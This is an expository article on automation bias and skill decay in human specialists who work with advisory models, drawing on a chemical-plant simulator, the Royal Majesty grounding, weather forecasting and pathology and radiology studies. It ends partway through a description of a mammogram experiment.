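# Automation bias among specialists: how experts come to confirm a model's output, with evidence from industry and aviation

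## Specialists, advisory systems and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the available evidence warrants, and so to miss its errors or act on them. It matters most for specialists, meaning people trained to judge a class of cases without a model, such as control room operators, pilots, materials inspectors and physicians. Many of them now work with an advisory system, software that recommends a judgement or an action and leaves the decision to a person. The model is the part of the system that produces the recommendation, whatever technique it uses. A specialist using such a system can make a wrong decision by trusting a bad recommendation, and over months or years can also lose the ability to judge cases alone. These two problems are easy to confuse but need different remedies.

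### A valve setting in a formaldehyde plant

In one scenario, an operator works in the control room of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Nitrogen flows into the methanol storage tank to keep its pressure steady while a pump draws methanol out. The automatic pressure controller fails, the nitrogen stops and the pressure begins to fall. If it falls far enough, air enters the tank and creates a flammable atmosphere, and in the worst case the tank implodes. The operator has to switch the nitrogen valve to manual and set it. A suggestion box on one of the screens shows the cause of the problem, the steps to take and an exact valve setting.

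Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) ran the upset and two others on a plant simulator with 47 participants, some of whom had the suggestion box (*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*). In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) report on 92 participants at the same simulated plant. These were chemical engineering master's students and some staff who knew the process.

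The box draws on two models. One is a probabilistic model, built from expert knowledge of the plant, that identifies the likely fault and a recommended range for the valve setting. The other, trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning), calculates an exact setting. The box displays the exact setting only if it falls within the range; otherwise it shows just the procedure and the range. An operator who agrees presses an acknowledge button and then makes the adjustment by hand.

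The valve setting does not change until the operator acts. The operator can enter the recommended figure, enter a different one, or ignore the recommendation and work through the written procedure for the alarm, which has its own range for the setting. The operator can also open displays of the tank and its readings with one click. Formally, the decision belongs to the operator, and the law can require this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the EU AI Act as requiring human overseers who can override a system's output and who stay alert to automation bias. How much the operator's decision adds to the model's depends on whether the operator compares the figure with anything before entering it.

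The figure in these experiments was correct by design. Abbas and colleagues treated it as the best available action and measured performance partly by how far participants departed from it. Larger departures were associated with worse outcomes for the plant. The simulator therefore illustrates the working arrangement well, but the experiments did not test what operators do with a wrong figure. The mistakes described below are hypothetical and set in the same plant.

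### Wrong advice, missed problems and lost skill

Suppose the model has misidentified the fault and its recommended nitrogen setting is too low. The operator enters the setting even though the pressure is still falling and the written procedure gives a higher range. This is a commission error, which means following a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it. The term applies whether the operator saw the pressure reading and discounted it or never looked at it.

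Suppose the nitrogen flow drops and the suggestion box stays blank. An operator who has come to rely on the box for warnings does not notice the drop, which an operator without the box would have caught by watching the pressure. Missing a problem because the system did not report it is called an omission error.

Both terms come from cockpit research in the 1990s, which also produced the name "automation bias". *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, defines them. Skitka wrote it after four years of work with the NASA researcher Kathleen Mosier. In one of the laboratory studies, undergraduates with an automated aid gave more correct responses overall than those without one, but missed far more of the events that the aid failed to flag.

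That mixed result is the reason for the words "more weight than the available evidence warrants". Following a good model is usually sensible. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) cites research syntheses which found that an aid starts to do more harm than good when its accuracy falls below roughly 70%, at least under high workload. An operator whose suggestion box is nearly always right has good reason to rely on it, but relying on it just as much when the pressure gauge contradicts it is automation bias.

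Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes justify. After a quiet year, our operator stops opening the tank display between alarms. The habit does harm only when the model fails, which may not happen for many shifts, so complacency is hard to detect from outcomes alone.

In a meta-analysis, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) define skill decay as the loss of trained or acquired skills or knowledge after periods of nonuse. For a specialist with an advisory system, the relevant skill is judging cases well without seeing the model's output. For example, an operator might once have adjusted the nitrogen by feel but then spent two years entering recommended figures. If the advisory system is out of service during an upset, the operator might overshoot, correct too far, and have to start again.

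The quickest way to distinguish automation bias and complacency from skill loss is to remove the advisory system. Macnamara and colleagues point out that without the automation, a person no longer shows bias or complacency, because there is no output to over-trust or leave unchecked. Any loss of skill remains after the system is removed.

Two operators can therefore have different problems. One spent twenty years on manual panels and now accepts whatever the system suggests after only a glance. This operator checks too little but could still run the tank alone. The other opens every display and studies the pressure trend before accepting, but has not chosen a setting unaided for years and can no longer tell from the trend whether the recommended figure is sensible. A reminder to pay attention might help the first operator but not the second, who is already paying attention and needs practice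 choosing settings unaided.

Research often blurs the difference between losing a skill and becoming less attentive. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, a review of 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) use "skill decay" to describe people becoming less aware of their situation and less likely to take over, which can happen even to a fully skilled operator. They also describe a vicious cycle linking the two problems, in which people who have lost the skill to take over depend even more on the automation. These people may not know this is happening. As Macnamara and colleagues observe, someone who has stopped doing a job altogether knows that they are no longer using the skill. A surgeon who operates every week with an AI assistant keeps seeing successful operations and has little reason to wonder how the next one would go without it.

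The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, which includes both overlooking problems and following wrong advice. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked through an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they held a more favourable view of AI. Annotation is quite different from running a chemical plant, and the report notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. It treats loss of skill separately, citing a study in which clinicians' unaided detection of tumours fell by about 6% after some months of AI assistance, and describes long-term evidence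 as lacking.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The best-known argument that automation can cause both problems at once predates the term "automation bias". Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied process operators, made it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper published four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Investigators had found that operator errors contributed to the accident. According to Strauch's 2017 tribute of the same title, managers, designers and regulators responded with calls to remove operators from such systems altogether. Bainbridge set out to explain why removing operators would not solve the problem.

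Her argument begins with the designer, who sees the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when something abnormal happens.

Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. The operator must also know the process well enough to diagnose a fault, and Bainbridge held that people build such knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Skill and knowledge both fade without use, so a "formerly experienced operator" who has been monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Operators also need a sense of what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators would come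 into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get the feel of the process, but someone responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

Operators have to take over when something is already wrong. They then face unusual conditions that demand more skill than average, though they have had less practice. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

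Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor automated systems well. Citing vigilance experiments from around 1950, she wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can replace this watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. A computer can also take more variables into account, and faster, than any person can follow, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If the plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, it is unclear by what standard the operator should accept or reject those decisions, and Bainbridge therefore called monitoring them "an impossible task".

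Most of the paper concerns automation that controls the plant itself, but a few lines about advice apply closely to the suggestion box. She noted that if an operator merely carries out a computer's instructions, the computer might as well activate a more reliable device. Operators who follow advice also react more slowly than those who work out the sequence themselves, and they get no practice in thinking. In the formaldehyde plant, the operator still does the manual part of the job by moving the valve, but the model has taken over the diagnosis and the choice of figure.

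Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out long sequences of steps with little human direction. They argue that prolonged use of agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. Their paper is a position paper, and they call the evidence that the irony applies to agents "emerging".

### What follows by logic and what needs evidence

Some steps in Bainbridge's argument need no experiment to support them. If designers automate the cases they can specify, people are left with the rest. Operators get no practice in handling the cases that the system handles, so they practice less often as its failures become rarer. Bainbridge saw that, by the same reasoning, the argument applies less to a plant with frequent alarms throughout the day, because its operators stay experienced.

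Her claim that monitoring is impossible is weaker than it sounds, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. An operator who could never have calculated the nitrogen setting can still see, a few minutes later, whether the tank pressure recovers. The claim applies fully when the result comes too late to act on or nobody ever learns it.

Whether unused skills fade, how fast, and which fade first are empirical questions. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports on skills with a motor component. It was done partly because earlier reviews, which had linked longer gaps in practice to greater loss, relied on a modest number of studies, most of them with short gaps. Even a precise answer would apply only in part to an operator who works every day and has given up just one component of the job.

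A study of airline pilots by Casner and colleagues, which Macnamara and colleagues discuss, offers a closer comparison. The pilots had flown mostly on autopilot during their careers. Their hand-flying was rusty but largely intact, while they had become much worse at keeping track of their position and at recognising and handling instrument failures. If that pattern holds elsewhere, Bainbridge was too pessimistic about manual control but right to worry about diagnosis, which is the task an advisory system takes over.

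Bainbridge also mentions a study from her own time in which computer assistance made performance worse for the opposite reason to over-reliance. The operator still made the decisions, and checking the computer only added to the work.

Another premise, usually unstated, is that routine work prepares people for abnormal cases. This is plausible, since an operator who regulates a healthy tank every day learns how quickly it responds. But if ordinary regulation teaches little about a failing controller, then automating it removes little useful practice, and an hour in a simulator with rare faults would do more good than a month of manual shifts. Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift, with simulator practice as the substitute where that was impossible. She also warned that simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, which limits any training scheme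 of this kind.

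## What an independent reference point is and how it is lost

An independent reference point is information about a case that a specialist can use to check a model's output. It must not depend on that output and must be able to show that the output is wrong. In the formaldehyde plant, the pressure gauge on the methanol tank qualifies. The diagnosis in the suggestion box does not, because it comes from the same software as the recommended setting. The date of the tank's last inspection does not come from the software, but it does not qualify either, because it could not show that a nitrogen setting was too low.

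One way to test a source is to imagine a particular error in the output and ask whether the source would then look any different. A working pressure gauge exposes a setting that is too low. But if the gauge is stuck and the model reads the same gauge, the reading and the recommendation will agree. Calling a check "independent" therefore means little until someone names the errors it could reveal. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) builds this into its method, in which an organisation first specifies an error it must detect and then works out what independent evidence would remain if a usual checking channel failed.

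### Four kinds of reference point

A specialist's own judgement is an independent reference point if the specialist records it before seeing the model's output. A judgement formed afterwards may lean towards the recommendation, and so may the memory of an earlier one. The specialist loses this reference point when the recommendation arrives with the case, as when the suggestion box fills in at the moment of the alarm. An operator could look away and write down a figure first, but few would do so during an upset unless a procedure required it.

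Direct evidence comes from instruments, samples or a walk through the plant. Specialists tend to lose it gradually, for example when a reading moves to a second screen or the plant cuts a sampling round because the model now estimates the value. In *Model blindness*, Parmar, Illingworth and Thomas (2021) propose a framework for this problem, arguing that model-based decision support can worsen performance by filtering out relevant information and presenting irrelevant information. Their simulations show that this could happen, but not how often it does.

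In an experiment described in *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, participants made a high-stakes decision with a recommender system, and some received relevant information that the system used to generate its suggestions. The information improved their performance and reduced over-reliance, and participants could tell when to trust the advice. However, someone who sees a model's inputs can catch bad reasoning from them but can't tell from the inputs alone that they are false.

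The later outcome is the reference point people most often take for granted. It is useless if it comes after everyone has moved on to other work, or if nobody connects it with the original decision. The decision can also prevent people from seeing the outcome. An inspector who scraps a part never learns whether it would have failed, and one who passes a part may never hear of it again. If an operator enters the recommended setting and the pressure recovers, the operator learns that the setting worked, but not whether a different one would have worked better.

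A second person or method that does not use the model being checked is an independent reference point. This could be a colleague working from the raw readings, a hand calculation or the written alarm procedure. Specialists lose this check when the colleague gets the same software, or when a manager retires the old method because it always gave the same answer as the new one.

### Lost access, lost ability and lost habit

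Specialists can lose any of these reference points in three ways. They lose access when the information no longer exists or no longer reaches them. They lose the ability to use it when it still reaches them but they can no longer interpret it. They lose the habit of checking when they could obtain the information and interpret it correctly, but do not look.

Someone investigating a missed error can separate these causes by giving the specialist the raw evidence and asking for a judgement. If there is no evidence to give, access was the problem. A poor judgement suggests lost ability, while a good one suggests lost habit, although people who know they are being tested may try harder than usual. Gan and Gan likewise distinguish experts who have lost track of the case from those who simply accept the aid's output and those whose skill has faded.

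In their economic model, an organisation could deliberately give up ability because a better automated checker reduces what human skill adds while the checker is working, and so reduces the reason to pay for practice. In their numerical example, an organisation with a very informative checker keeps no routine practice. It detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works and 21.5% when the checker first fails. With a less informative checker, the organisation detects 86.8% while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not measurements.

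### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston, ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board were hurt. The official investigation report, the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), describes a bridge with many apparent checks on the ship's position, several of which relied on the same faulty source.

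About an hour after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without correcting for wind or current. It chirped for one second and showed two small abbreviations on its screen, but it was in the chart room behind the main console. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to detect the change, so it kept steering by the estimated positions. For more than 34 hours, wind and sea pushed the ship west while the map display showed it on course.

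The master required his officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour. They took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plotted positions always matched the map. The investigators concluded that this plotting "in no way verified the validity of the GPS data".

The autopilot also had an alarm that compared the GPS position with its own calculated position and sounded if the two differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was using dead reckoning, it relied on the same compass and speed log as the autopilot, so the two positions drifted together and the alarm did not sound.

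The master then asked his officers whether they had seen the buoys marking the route. The chief officer had found a radar target at about the time, bearing and distance he expected for the first buoy. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye, and the target was probably a different buoy well to the west. The second officer said he had seen the next buoy when he had not. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", so the report that the master took for a visual sighting was based on the GPS.

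Several sources on board could have exposed the error. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position when the crew checked it after the grounding. The depth alarm was at its harbour setting of 0 metres. At the usual 3 metres, it might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the ship ran aground. Lookouts reported red lights that are not usually visible from the normal route, and then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action.

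The main problem was that the officers had lost the habit of checking a second source. They were qualified and experienced, and the master had spent 32 years at sea, but the NTSB suggested that three and a half years of reliable GPS may have persuaded them that such checks were unnecessary. Checking was also harder because the console could show only one position source at a time. The investigators also thought the officers probably did not know about the alarm's limitation. To recognise that the alarm was no longer an independent check, they would have needed to know which instruments fed which calculation.

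The ship's system steered as well as displaying a position, so it did more than advise. But the officers were still responsible for verifying the position, like any specialist reviewing a model's output.

### Two reviewers, two estimates, one source

A common safeguard is to have two people approve a decision. Suppose that each reviewer, working from the raw evidence, misses one in five of the model's errors, and that their misses are unrelated. They would both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the errors. If both consult the model first and accept whatever looks reasonable, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the share both miss could stay close to 20% or go higher. Real pairs usually fall in between, since some errors are hard for everyone. The second reviewer can still catch the first reviewer's own slips, such as a mistyped figure, but provides a check on the model only by recording a judgement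 before seeing the model's recommendation or a colleague's verdict based on it.

Measurements can share a source in a less visible way. Plants often use software to estimate a quantity that is awkward to measure continuously, such as the concentration of formaldehyde in the product. The software calculates it from temperatures and flows, using a formula that engineers have fitted to past laboratory samples. If they trained the advisory model on the same samples, the estimate still looks independent because it doesn't use the model's output. But if the laboratory's analyser was reading two percentage points high at the time, the estimate and the model will agree because both contain the same error.

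The estimate cannot serve as a reference point for that error under the definition above, because it would be the same whether or not the model was wrong. It could still reveal a programming fault in the advisory model, or a broken thermometer that only one of the two uses. A fresh sample would reveal the shared error if the laboratory had recalibrated the analyser, but not if the analyser still had the same fault.

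### Weather forecasters and the next day's weather

Weather forecasters can come to confirm a model's output even though the next day's weather gives them an independent check on it. One of the clearest early warnings about this came from a forecaster, Leonard Snellman, who was chief of scientific services for the western region of the US National Weather Service. In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977), he wrote that a forecaster could come to work, accept the computer's guidance, put it into words and go home without using any meteorological knowledge. He called the slow spread of this practice "meteorological cancer".

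Snellman blamed incentives as well as convenience. Forecasters were usually criticized for departing from the guidance if they were wrong, but seldom praised if they were right. He also quoted a letter from J. S. Sawyer, a retired British meteorologist, who regretted that forecasters no longer held daily map discussions. Without them, forecasters heard fewer second opinions, and they were also forming fewer initial opinions of their own.

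The actual weather did not prevent this because forecasters see it only after they have had to decide whether to trust that day's guidance. Past outcomes can show how far to trust the model in general, but only if someone keeps a record of them. Even then, a forecaster who passes on the guidance unchanged gets the same score as the guidance. The forecaster and the guidance have to be scored separately to find out whether the forecaster contributed anything.

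The western region began doing this in December 1975. Each week it calculated how much each office's rain probabilities improved on the computer's and ranked the offices. According to Snellman, forecasters then produced the best rain forecasts the region had ever issued, and their lead over the computer for the later parts of the forecast period was the largest yet. This evidence is thin because it covers one winter, has no comparison group, and comes from a scheme that scored only two stations in each office's area, where forecasters may have concentrated their effort. But it fits the idea that they had lost the habit of independent judgement more than the ability, since weekly scores are unlikely to have restored a lost skill so quickly.

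The choice of score matters too. Snellman reported that forecasters correctly predicted 28% of cloud ceilings below 1,000 feet and the guidance predicted 11%, yet the official scoring system rated the two about equal. He thought the official system missed what mattered to pilots, although hit rates don't account for false alarms.

As the guidance got better, forecasters found it harder to improve on. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) compared two decades of national forecasts with the weather that followed. For heavy rain on the first day, forecasters scored 20–40% better than two American models and 5–15% better than the leading European one. They did not beat the best automated product, which combined many model runs and corrected for known biases. The meteorologist Cliff Mass (2018) used the Weather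 Service's own temperature statistics and found that an automated blend did as well as the forecasters or better for forecasts up to a week ahead.

Forecasters may still know things the models miss. In *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity*, Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026) gave a prediction model the written discussions that the National Hurricane Center publishes with its forecasts, along with 13 numerical measures of each storm and its surroundings. Adding the text reduced the average error in 24-hour wind forecasts from 9.89 to 8.90 knots. Some of that gain may come from human judgement. But forecasters write the discussions after consulting other models, and publish them at least three hours after the time the numerical data describe, so the text also includes other models' output and newer data.

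Hurricane forecasting shows how a second method can lose its independence even when everyone acts sensibly. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AI model predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecast, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). It was ahead again in early September 2026. The Hurricane Center began incorporating the model into its official forecasts in 2025, according to Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). This was a reasonable response to the model's record, but it makes agreement between the official forecast and the model weaker evidence than it would have been before.

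Forecasters still check their forecasts against outcomes. The *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) scores the 2025 official forecasts alongside the models available at the time. In the Atlantic, the official track forecasts beat their recent average at every lead time, while the intensity forecasts did worse. Such comparisons can also show where forecasters should not trust a model. The European forecasting centre's AI model did very well on storm tracks in 2025 but, as Local 10 put it, showed "no skill whatsoever" on intensity. A forecaster who knows this can discount the model's wind speeds for the next storm, even without a better figure.

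An independent source can also be wrong. Before Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, conventional models initially pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle. The storm came ashore in Florida. When independent sources disagree, at least one is wrong, but it takes further evidence to tell which.

### Why checking requires independence

The claim that a check needs an independent reference point can be set out in steps:

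1. A check can tell right outputs from wrong ones only if approval is more likely when the output is right than when it is wrong.
2. Whether the reviewer approves depends on the information the reviewer uses, and otherwise on things unrelated to whether the output is right, such as tiredness or chance.
3. Without an independent reference point, the reviewer has only the output, material derived from it, and facts that would look the same whether it was right or wrong.
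4. So, for any given output, the reviewer is as likely to approve it when it is wrong as when it is right. The check cannot tell the two apart.

In symbols, the conclusion is P(approve | *x*, right) = P(approve | *x*, wrong), where *x* is the output. By Bayes' rule, approval then does not change the probability that the output is correct. Say the model recommends a valve setting of 40% on a hundred occasions and is right on 95 of them. If the operator approves all hundred, 95% of the approved settings are right. If the operator rejects one in ten at random, about 95% of the approved settings are still right, because the operator rejects correct settings at the same rate as wrong ones, even though this stops some errors.

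The third step is the most open to dispute, because few specialists have nothing else to go on. They glance at a gauge or remember how the tank behaved last week, and a little independent information makes their approval worth a little more. Whether a particular reviewer has any depends on the workplace and can't be inferred from a job title or an approval button. Gan and Gan similarly argue that experts are worth having because they catch more errors, which a sign-off alone does not achieve.

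### Errors that look wrong and errors that don't

Specialists can catch many errors without independent information about the case. They know that a valve cannot open to 140%, and they notice when a recommendation to increase the nitrogen comes with a diagnosis of excess pressure. This is a good reason to have knowledgeable reviewers. But with general knowledge alone, they can't distinguish the cases where a recommended opening of 40% is right from those where it is wrong.

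The *Royal Majesty* had both obvious and hidden position errors. Before the accident voyage, the GPS signal had sometimes degraded and made the map on the radar display jump about. The officers called this "chopping", and they knew not to trust the position while it lasted. On the way to Boston, the position was wrong but the map moved smoothly along the planned route, so the officers did not see the sign of failure they had learned to recognise.

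A plausibility check therefore misses errors that resemble correct answers. The model may give the standard remedy for a fault the plant does not have, or a figure that is slightly too low every time. Omission errors are even harder to catch, because when the model suggests nothing, there is no output to check. A specialist may also doubt a correct answer, since the right response to a rare fault can look strange to someone who has never seen one.

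Software can run many of these plausibility checks before the specialist sees anything. The suggestion box in the formaldehyde plant already withholds an exact setting if it falls outside the recommended range. This protects the operator from absurd figures, but any wrong figure that still appears will be believable, and the operator has to look at the tank to catch it.

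## How a specialist comes to accept a wrong recommendation

Suppose the pressure in the methanol tank is falling and the suggestion box recommends opening the nitrogen valve to 40%, when the tank needs about 60%. The pressure gauge works and the range in the written procedure excludes 40%, so the operator could catch the error. Several ordinary habits of judgement still make the operator likely to enter 40%. These habits do little harm when the figure is right, so the operator has had no reason to drop them.

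### The recommended figure as a starting point

The box fills in as the alarm sounds, so the operator sees 40% before forming a view of the case. People tend to adjust too little from the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring. An operator who thinks 40% looks a bit low might settle on 45%, but might have arrived at 60% by starting from the pressure trend.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number can anchor people's judgements. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and the roll influenced their choice. A good model's output is a far better starting point than a dice roll, and moving towards it is often correct, but a wrong output also sways a specialist's judgement.

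Researchers measure this pull as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

If an operator first estimates 60%, then sees a recommendation of 40% and enters 50%, they have moved halfway towards the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports in its research review that people move about 30% of the way towards advice on average, although moving halfway would generally be sensible if the advice is independent of their own estimate. The measure requires a first estimate, so an operator who sees the recommendation before making one can't tell how far it has shifted the final figure.

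An operator who sees a figure on the screen can also fail to notice that they don't know the answer themselves. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions, chosen because the AI's advice on them was wrong, and let them decline to answer. When the advice was available, participants almost stopped declining, whether they had asked for it or it appeared unasked. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without AI, yet were nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes made them more careful, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. The participants were not specialists answering questions in their own field. Still, an operator who sees a precise figure may not think to call a colleague, as they might have if the box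 were blank.

### The cost of checking

To check the figure, the operator has to open the tank display, read the trend and find the right page of the procedure. Suppose this takes two minutes during an upset, the model is wrong in one case in a hundred, and a check catches four out of five errors. The operator will then make 125 checks on average, taking more than four hours in total, for each error caught.

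Whether that is worthwhile depends on the damage an error would do. A check pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *d* the chance that the check reveals the error, *L* the loss it would prevent and *c* the cost of checking. If a wrong setting would cost ten hours of production, the check is worth 0.01 × 0.8 × 600 = 4.8 minutes and takes two. If the model is wrong only once in a thousand cases, the check is worth about half a minute, and skipping it is reasonable. If the loss is an imploded tank, the check is worth making in both cases.

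The operator has to estimate *p* from experience, and a run of correct outputs is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that is wrong one time in ten still gets ten cases in a row right about 35% of the time. An average error rate can also mislead, because a model that is wrong in one case in a hundred over a year may be wrong in one in three when an instrument has failed, which is when the operator most needs to check.

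Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee AI systems may become harder and more expensive for organisations as the systems become more reliable. One reason may be that overseers' complacency rarely shows in the results.

### Trust and self-confidence

An operator who does look at the gauge must still decide whether to believe the automation or their own judgement. John Lee and Neville Moray (1992), whose work Rosbach and colleagues summarise, found that people weigh their trust in the automation against their confidence in themselves, and are more likely to follow it when their trust is greater. An operator who becomes less sure of their own judgement can therefore come to rely more on a system that hasn't changed.

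Disagreeing with a model may reduce a specialist's confidence. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports on an experiment in which 440 people received advice that was labelled as coming from AI and contradicted their judgements. Their confidence fell, especially among those who rejected the advice. If the effect lasts, an operator who correctly overrides one bad figure could be more inclined to accept the next, though this experiment alone can't show that.

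A specialist can also be misled when the model agrees with them. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* describes an MIT study from November 2026, which found that AI assistance can make a team perform worse if the person doesn't realise that the AI's output repeats what they already know. For example, an operator who has read the pressure gauge may take the model's matching diagnosis as a second opinion, although it is based on the same gauge.

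Trust in a computer seems to matter more when its output is easy to check. In an early study by Skitka and colleagues, participants could easily see information that contradicted the computer, but those who believed computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow it anyway. In a later study, the same belief made little difference. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports the researchers' explanation that vigilance and effort matter far more than belief when information is harder to get.

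### Parasuraman and Manzey's attention account

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined these influences in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. People who trust a system because of its record or reputation pay less attention to the raw information behind its output, and other tasks compete for the attention this frees. The result is complacency in people who monitor a system and automation bias in people who use a decision aid. Each shift without a problem makes this division of attention seem sensible, while a failure that the person notices makes it seem less so.

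On this account, the operator might accept 40% because two other alarms are sounding and the nitrogen problem already seems to have an answer. The operator might also open the tank display and look at the pressure without taking in what it means. Automation bias can also occur without competing tasks. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found it in single tasks such as reading electrocardiograms.

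Parasuraman and Manzey also identified features of a system that increase the bias, such as recommending a specific action instead of only supporting the person's analysis, or not showing how confident the system is in each case. The suggestion box recommends a specific action because it gives an exact valve setting.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the output without consulting readily available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person knows about that evidence and follows the output anyway. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* showed the weak form when they didn't consult the Loran-C receiver, and probably the strong form when the second officer did nothing about the lookouts' reports.

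The weak and strong forms need different remedies. An operator with the weak form would probably change the setting if someone pointed at the gauge. An operator with the strong form has already seen the gauge and trusted the model more. An operator who looks at the display but doesn't take it in falls somewhere between the two, and would look like a careful checker in any log of which screens people opened.

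Following a model against contrary evidence isn't always a mistake, because the evidence may be wrong. Suppose the model is right in 95% of cases, the gauge in 90%, their errors are unrelated, and they now disagree so that exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the model is

(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 68%

With a gauge that is right 99% of the time, the chance that the model is right when the two disagree falls to about 16%. Deferring to the model is then biased, although it was reasonable with the less reliable gauge. The operator therefore has to know how reliable the gauge is to judge whether to defer.

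Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors by people whose workload made checking impossible. If a plant gives an operator five seconds per recommendation, even a more vigilant operator would not have time to check the contrary evidence available, so the plant needs more staff or fewer alarms.

### Pathologists who changed a correct estimate

Pathologists estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests are unreliable when the percentage is too low. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists, to make this estimate for 20 images. They first worked without AI, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with a real AI model's estimate on the screen. The model was very accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the others. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

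An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, since direct DNA sequencing requires at least that share of tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert switched to the model's side of 25%. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in the other 38. The researchers report those 38 errors out of 560 estimates as an automation bias rate of 7%.

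That figure is based on all 560 estimates, including those for which the model was right and those for which the expert was wrong to begin with, so it doesn't measure how often experts give in to wrong advice. The rate must have been higher among the cases in which wrong advice contradicted a correct first estimate. But some experts would have switched sides without the model, because people asked the same question twice often give different answers. No group repeated the task unaided, so the study can't separate those changes from the effect of the advice.

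The countdown did not make wrong switches more common, with 19 in each condition. But the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. With so few cases and such varied errors, this difference is only suggestive. There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the model when they had less time. Their average reliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

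The aid reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Estimates can therefore move closer to the truth on most images even when more of the switches across the clinical threshold are harmful than helpful.

The researchers also calculated that the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 in the final estimate and the model's had a weight of 0.44. When the model was further from the truth than the expert had been, its weight dropped to 0.30, so the experts discounted poor advice but apparently did not ignore it. These weights probably overstate the model's influence, because a second look at the image would bring many estimates closer to the truth, and so closer to a good model's output, even if the expert ignored the model.

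### Mammograms and whether expertise protects

Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in radiologists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes their experiment, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

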